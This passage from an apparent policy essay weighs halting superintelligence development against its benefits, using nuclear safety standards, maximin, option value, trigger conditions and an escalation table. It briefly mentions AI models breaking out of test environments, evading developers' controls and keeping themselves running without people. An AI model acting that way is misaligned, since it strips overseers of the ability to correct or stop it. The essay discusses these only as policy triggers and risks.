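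Häggström also doubts that the model reflects what people want. He expects that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. This is a guess, and surveys of attitudes to extinction are less clear. A commenter replying to Bostrom's critics cites research by Schubert and colleagues, in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way.

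### Whether a 10% risk is intolerable

Many people think a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable whatever the benefits. Axios points out that almost nobody would tolerate such a risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), Russell argues that if people accept a one-in-ten-million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year, they should accept at most a one-in-100-million chance of extinction, and perhaps only one in a billion. He concludes that AI systems are between 100,000 and a million times too dangerous.

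American nuclear standards are looser than Russell's starting figure. According to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the commission's 1983 objective was that a large-scale core melt should have less than a one in 10,000 chance of happening per year of reactor operation. In 1986 it proposed a guideline of one in a million for a large release of radioactive material. Russell's figure is 1,000 times stricter than the core-melt objective and ten times stricter than the release guideline.

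Even with the figure corrected, a 10% risk of extinction is far higher than the commission's standards for reactors would allow. The commission also wants reactor accidents to add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden accidental death for people living nearby. Americans' yearly risk of dying in an accident was about 5 in 10,000 in the 1980s, so the limit was about 5 in 10 million. A 10% chance of extinction over a decade is roughly 1% a year for every person on Earth, or 20,000 times that limit.

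Nuclear safety standards take account of the alternatives. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission says the risk to society from nuclear plants should be comparable to or lower than the risk from other practical ways of generating electricity. In 1980 its advisory committee estimated that pollution from a coal plant generating 10 billion kilowatt-hours would kill 10 to 200 people, and suggested that a nuclear plant generating the same amount should cause no more than ten delayed cancer deaths.

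The alternative to building a superintelligence is medical research with existing models and specialised systems. It would probably be slower, but it would not risk everyone's life. If it could deliver many of the same cures within a few decades, a 10% risk of extinction would be very hard to justify. Bostrom's surgery comparison is strongest if no safer treatment is coming, and he accepts that effective anti-ageing medicine from another source could justify a much longer wait.

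Nuclear engineers also have better evidence for their risk estimates. Until 1975 they had no method for quantifying the overall risk of a power reactor, so regulators relied on pessimistic assumptions, strong containment and distance from towns. AI regulators are in a similar position today. They have good reason to copy those precautions, but much less reason to demand proof that a risk is only one in a million, because nobody could yet provide it.

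Even with good numbers, people would still have to judge how much risk is acceptable. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) cites the view of Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, that whether people accept a risk cannot be separated from how they perceive and evaluate it. The nuclear advisory committee made such a judgement when it proposed giving one accident with many early deaths slightly more weight than many accidents with one or two deaths each.

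### Precaution, maximin and the anti-catastrophe principle

The precautionary principle, which the European Commission explained in a 2000 communication, is one approach that tries to avoid relying on probabilities. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that the principle is a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. Lawyers still dispute its exact legal meaning. Even if Druzin and colleagues are right, a duty to act does not settle whether a state should require a licence or impose a ban.

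An article in Scientific American rejects shutting AI down as a precaution, because people care a great deal about its likely benefits and catastrophe is highly uncertain. It recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, improving pandemic surveillance and investing in AI safety research. These steps would limit some of the ways an AI could kill people. Like other arguments from lost benefits, this one is weaker against a halt than against destruction.

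Maximin is a stricter rule, which tells people to choose the option with the best worst case. If the worst result of continuing is extinction and the worst result of a halt is a long delay in medical progress, maximin favours the halt, even if the chance of extinction is one in a trillion, because the rule ignores probabilities. It would also stop people from crossing the road to see a friend. The philosopher John Rawls, who made maximin famous, thought it suited only unusual situations in which people cannot estimate the probabilities, care little about gains above a secure minimum, and could face intolerable outcomes if they chose any other option.

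AI may meet the first and last conditions, but Bostrom would deny that it meets the second, because he thinks the possible gains are enormous. Maximin also gives no clear answer if every option could end in extinction. A halt, for example, might fail because a secret project builds superintelligence anyway. The worst cases would then be equally bad, and a government would have to compare their probabilities.

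The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has proposed a narrower rule, the anti-catastrophe principle, for cases where the worst outcomes would be catastrophic and nobody can give them reliable probabilities. Under it, regulators should pay special attention to eliminating those outcomes, while looking for the cheapest effective way to do so and counting the dangers their precautions create. This fits proportionality well. It would easily support securing model weights, for example, because doing so is cheap and could hardly cause a catastrophe.

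Drastic measures are harder to justify under Sunstein's principle because they carry catastrophic risks too. Suppose that striking another country's data centres would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point but bring a 5% chance of a nuclear war that killed 2 billion people. Among people now alive, the strike would save 80 million lives on average and kill 100 million, so it would fail the expected-value rule. If 100 billion future people also counted, and the war did not affect how many of them were born, the strike would save 1.08 billion lives on average and would pass the rule.

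Concern for future generations can therefore support risking a nuclear war as well as delaying superintelligence. But if one in five such wars led to extinction, directly or because desperate governments built unsafe AI, the strike's 5% chance of causing war would add one percentage point (5% × 20%) to the risk of extinction. That would cancel the strike's whole benefit, and nobody knows these numbers well enough to rule it out.

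### Disagreements about facts and values

Two people can disagree about a halt because they expect different outcomes or because they care about different things. Suppose a ten-year halt would cut the risk of extinction by a third but lead to 620 million deaths that superintelligence would have prevented. The table shows how many lives the halt would save on average.

| Risk of extinction without the halt | Counting only people now alive | Also counting 100 billion future people |
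|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 8 million: halt fails | 108 million: halt fails |
| 3% | 80 million: halt fails | 1.08 billion: halt passes |
| 30% | 800 million: halt passes | 10.8 billion: halt passes |

When the risk is 0.3% or 30%, counting future people doesn't change the answer, so people who disagree about future generations could still agree on policy. At 3%, the decision depends on whether future people count. The number of lives lost to the halt is also partly a question of fact. If superintelligence would have prevented only a tenth of the deaths, the halt would lead to 62 million deaths and would be justified unless the risk was 0.3% and future people weren't counted.

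LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree mainly about facts, since LeCun thinks doom is very unlikely and Yampolskiy thinks it is almost certain. Better evidence about whether researchers can control advanced systems could narrow their disagreement. Häggström and Bostrom disagree more about values: whose interests count, how much risk is worth taking for a longer life, and whose consent a developer needs. Häggström notes that Bostrom has not abandoned his earlier view that superintelligence could well cause extinction.

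Some disputes involve both predictions and values. For example, people can disagree about whether a halt would lead to totalitarianism and about how much liberty to give up for a lower risk of extinction. Legislatures often settle value questions by voting, but a national vote on superintelligence would leave out most of the people at risk, including everyone in other countries and everyone not yet born.

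## Reversible measures and the value of waiting

People who disagree about the size of the danger, or about whose interests count, can still agree on what to try first, because some measures can be reversed. A government can lift a halt next year, but it cannot restore a destroyed model if the data and methods behind it are also gone. Economists use the term "option value" for the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

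### Where the idea comes from

In 1974, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and a separate paper by the French economist Claude Henry examined irreversible decisions, such as developing a wild area. Suppose clearing a forest for farmland is certain to be worth 100. Keeping the forest has an even chance of being worth 180, if its plants turn out to yield new medicines, or nothing, if they don't. Keeping it is worth 90 on average, so clearing it looks better.

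Now suppose that biologists could settle the question in a year, and that the delay would reduce the value of the farmland to 90. The owner would keep a valuable forest and clear a worthless one, so waiting is worth

0.5 × 180 + 0.5 × 90 = 135

That is 35 more than clearing the forest at once, and the difference is the option value. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, calls it quasi-option value. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) shows that it is the value of the information, which the owner can use only if the forest is still standing. Even an owner indifferent to risk would wait, but waiting gains nothing if no new information will arrive.

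Option value can also be small. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how much the forests benefit the rest of the world.

### Halting or destroying a technology

Suppose a government has to choose between destroying a technology and halting its development while researchers find out whether it is dangerous. Destruction removes the danger but forfeits a benefit B. The halt itself causes a loss c. The technology is dangerous with probability p, and the halt fails with probability f. If the technology is dangerous and the halt fails, there is a further loss L.

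expected cost of destruction = B

expected cost of the halt = c + p × B + f × p × L

The term p × B is there because people who learn that the technology is dangerous will give it up after all. Subtracting it from both sides shows that the halt is better when

(1 − p) × B > c + f × p × L

Let p be 0.1, B 100, c 5 and L 10,000. The left side is then 90. If the halt's chance of failing, f, is 1%, the right side is 15 and the halt is much better. If f is 10%, the right side is 105 and destruction is better. The two options are equally good when f is 8.5%.

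| Chance that the technology is dangerous | Highest chance of failure at which the halt is still better |
|---|---|
| 1% | 94% |
| 10% | 8.5% |
| 50% | 0.9% |
| 90% | 0.06% |

Someone who is nearly sure of the danger has little to learn by waiting and a lot to lose, so they would need the halt to be almost perfect. This is one reason people with very different estimates of the danger rarely persuade each other that a pause is worth the risk.

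The example makes two strong assumptions. One is that destruction always works, which favours destroying the technology. If destruction fails with probability d, the right side becomes c + (f − d) × p × L. With f at 10% and d at 5%, the right side is 55, and the halt is again the better choice. With the original numbers, destruction has to be at least 8.5 percentage points more reliable than the halt to justify choosing it. An attack on data centres that only delays a project by a year or two would probably not meet that standard.

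The other assumption, that researchers always reach the right answer, favours the halt. If they wrongly declared a dangerous technology safe 5% of the time, the right side would rise by about 50. With f at 1%, the halt would still be the better choice, by 90 to about 65. At an error rate of 10%, the halt would be the worse choice.

### What people can learn during a halt

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish learning by doing, which comes from developing and using a technology, from learning by waiting, which needs only time. A halt prevents most learning by doing. In their model, nobody can scale the technology back down, and the firm developing it is more willing to take risks than society is. They prove that the policy with the best worst-case result in this model is for the government to cap how fast the firm may scale up and adjust the cap as evidence arrives.

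The firm may go slower than the cap allows, and society benefits if it does, since a firm with a taste for risk holds back only when it sees some value in waiting, perhaps because it knows something the regulator doesn't. The cap is also the only policy with this guarantee that a government would never have reason to abandon partway. The model does not determine where the cap should be, and bad enough evidence could turn the cap into a halt, with no growth permitted.

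In June 2026 Koh and Sanguanmoo judged that the 2023 call for a pause had been premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from them. A few weeks later, AI agents attacked real targets. These incidents partly support learning by doing, because researchers discovered a fault they might never have found in a weaker model, but this approach works only if people can survive the mistakes.

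Waiting teaches people little unless safety research is productive. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a regulator that makes two promises: to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling, and to delay development by no more than twelve months, so that a rival does not take the lead. In Gan's scenario, the final model would be 57 times too dangerous without new safety work, so researchers have to halve the danger almost six times. Each halving takes about three months even if the company devotes all its compute to safety, which makes 17.2 months in total. Development would take 18 months at full speed, so the regulator has at most 30. It can keep both promises only if

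productivity of safety research ≥ 17.2 / 30 ≈ 57% of the assumed level

Even that may not be enough, because the company also needs compute for development. Gan proposes doing safety research first and then developing at the original pace. Compute quadruples each year in the scenario, so a company that starts development a year late can match that pace with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and can put much of the rest into safety. If safety research is just productive enough for the company to keep both promises under this plan, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services.

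These percentages are forecasters' judgements, since nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. Bostrom's model similarly favours an early launch if research barely reduces the risk. A more robust result is that a late pause cannot make up for an earlier breach of the ceiling, because people have already run that risk by the time the pause begins.

### Changes that nobody could undo

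Continuing as before can also have irreversible effects. The OECD notes that a government that waits for better climate science avoids spending money it could never recover, but the planet may warm irreversibly in the meantime. For AI, Barnett lists fifteen developments that could take away governments' ability to restrain it.

| How hard to reverse | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | More efficient training methods; new kinds of AI that need far less compute, or that gain ability by running for longer; training a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing AI that can keep itself running without people |
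| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; training spread over many small sites; failure of limits on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes |
| Reversible | Evasion of chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states' refusal to accept inspections; lack of enforcement |

The developments in the first row are knowledge or software, which people can copy. They also make one another more likely. For example, better methods enable more developers to build a dangerous model, and untracked chips make those methods harder to police.

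The ratings are Barnett's own judgements, and they do not distinguish sudden losses from gradual ones. Publishing a dangerous model's weights could end control over it within a day. More efficient methods reduce control year by year, and for a while governments can respond by monitoring smaller clusters. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that reversibility is a matter of degree and that a delay can mean missing an opportunity.

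Barnett warns that nobody knows where the points of no return are, such as how many untracked chips would be too many. Governments might recognise a threshold only after crossing it, so Barnett wants them to act early, while preparation still takes few resources.

### Preparing for a halt without starting one

Barnett would begin by locating AI chips and requiring new ones to report their location in order to work. Governments would discourage sales to small buyers, who could rent computing power from large data centres instead, and would use export controls to keep chip production in a few places. AI companies would have to report their models' capabilities and any incidents. The United States and China would share information about their data centres and progress, partly to build the trust needed for later inspections.

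He would also fund research on monitoring that can distinguish training from inference. Without monitoring they trusted, governments might agree to a halt only if everyone switched off their chips, and people would lose the AI they already use. In the worked example, good monitoring would reduce both c and f.

Suppose that preparation raises the chance that a future halt would work from 50% to 60%. With p at 0.1 and L at 10,000, this is worth

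0.1 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 100

so preparation that costs 2 looks like a bargain.

The objection is that preparing to restrain AI is already a restriction, which governments could abuse or never remove. A cloud company can cut off a small laboratory that has to rent its chips. A government could use the chip register to find and harass its critics. A 10% chance of lasting abuse that caused a loss of 1,000 would mean an expected loss of 100, which would cancel the whole gain. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) warns that someone might also spend money to keep limits in place after AI had become safe.

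Scher and colleagues suggest narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards. These would make abuse harder, but a government intent on abusing its powers could ignore them at home. The risk of abuse counts most against limits on who may own chips, and very little against paying for research on monitoring or requiring a few large companies to report what their models can do. Governments should therefore assess the proportionality of each preparation separately, and could start with those that restrict almost nobody.

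### Triggers set in advance

To help keep a restriction from coming too late or lasting too long, a government should decide beforehand what will trigger it, give it an expiry date, review it when important evidence appears, and state what would allow it to end.

Deciding on the trigger early matters because a company about to release a profitable model, or a government afraid of a rival, has a motive to explain away a warning. Existing commitments are often vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of companies' safety policies, criticises one company for promising to "pause development when necessary" without specifying what would make it necessary. Amodei's waiting period has a fairly definite initial length, but its trigger, a "significantly" more capable model, is vaguer.

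A usable trigger is one that outsiders can observe. The AI Futures Project has suggested a limit of 1% existential risk per company per month, but independent assessors would have to estimate that figure and could easily disagree. They could agree more easily that a model had broken out of a test environment or had helped a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure. The law should also name who decides whether the trigger has been met and set a deadline for the decision.

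### Expiry dates and reviews

Finke surveyed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence and the environment. None specifies how to tell that its purpose has been achieved and the whole treaty can end. Their rules on ending mostly cover how an unhappy member may leave.

An expiry date without such a condition can produce opposite results. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, had an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals, had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years. The two governments used the extension, Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has now expired, although the arsenals are still dangerous.

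Finke recommends that an international limit on training compute last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. A country could withdraw at four months' notice because of extraordinary events, such as a non-member building a rival data centre. Finke chose four months because that is roughly the fastest anyone has built a leading AI data centre.

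The MIRI treaty's vetoes could keep a halt going too long, but Finke's plan could let a limit end too soon, because a government that wanted it to end could refuse every proposed condition and wait. Finke acknowledges that developers who expected the limit to lapse could also prepare for a surge. Governments could reduce both problems by agreeing to replace an expired halt with licensing, so that developers would still have to show that their models are safe.

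A bill in Maine shows how a legislature can combine an expiry date with a review. According to the Maine House Democrats, it would have stopped the state and its municipalities from approving data centres of 20 megawatts or more until 1 November 2027. w.media's *Maine Legislature approves temporary ban on large data center development* explains that a council would have studied concerns about electricity prices, the grid and the environment, and reported by 1 February 2027. Legislators would then have had nine months to act on the findings before the ban expired.

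Governor Janet Mills vetoed Maine's bill to pause data centers in April 2026 because it made no exception for a project in Jay, a town that had lost its paper mill (Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers* (2026)). The bill's fixed end date did not overcome this objection, but an exemption procedure like the Montreal Protocol's might have.

### Conditions for lifting a measure

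Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a federal moratorium with no end date. w.media reports that their bill would halt new AI data centres until federal safeguards are in place. This condition ties the halt to its purpose, but Congress may be deadlocked over the safeguards for years. Maine's bill had the opposite weakness, because its moratorium would have ended on a set date whatever the council found. A measure with both a condition and a review date would avoid both problems.

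It is hard to write a good condition for lifting a restriction. An absence of accidents during a halt is weak evidence that ending it would be safe, since the halt itself may be preventing them, and someone who wanted the halt to continue could cause an incident on purpose. Finke rates progress in safety research and society's preparedness as more accurate guides but harder to verify. In one experiment Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours attacking an AI system, and none of them got harmful output in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days, so a condition based on the first test would have lifted the restriction too soon.

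The restoration of Fable 5 in the summer of 2026 came closer to a sound procedure. The US government had imposed restrictions in response to a particular method of bypassing the model's safeguards, and the model returned with a classifier that blocked that method. *The Law of Stop* argues that current provisions for stopping AI almost entirely neglect this kind of staged, evidence-based reopening.

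### The order of escalation

Together, these rules give a sequence that starts with gathering information and moves to less reversible measures only when milder ones fall short. The entries below are examples that a legislature would have to make much more precise.

| Measure | Possible trigger | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting, outside tests and chip tracking | A developer approaches the capabilities of the leading models | After five years, unless the legislature renews it |
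| Ban on releasing one model | Evaluators find a dangerous ability without adequate safeguards | When a repaired version passes an independent test |
| Ban on training or using that model internally | The model evades its developer's controls | When evaluators confirm that the controls work |
| International halt | Several developers approach abilities that nobody knows how to control | When agreed safety conditions are met, with a review every two years |
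| Disabling a violator's chips | A developer breaks the halt and refuses inspection | When inspectors have access and the illegal work has stopped |
| Destroying the chips | Nothing reversible can stop an imminent catastrophe | Cannot be undone |

A ban on releasing weights comes early in the sequence because a government can lift the ban later but cannot recall published weights. Destruction comes last because it cannot be undone. Before destroying chips, a government should have to explain why it could not seize them or cut off their power, either of which would stop the work and leave the chips intact. Deleting an unreleased model's weights can come sooner if the developer cannot prevent their theft.

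Governments should try a milder measure first only if they would have time to see it fail and still impose a stricter one. Suppose a developer plans to publish a model's weights in six weeks and a thorough test takes ten. Waiting for the result before acting would be riskier than a temporary ban, because nobody could recall the weights if the model failed. A ten-week ban would delay publication by four weeks if the model passed, and it would expire automatically.
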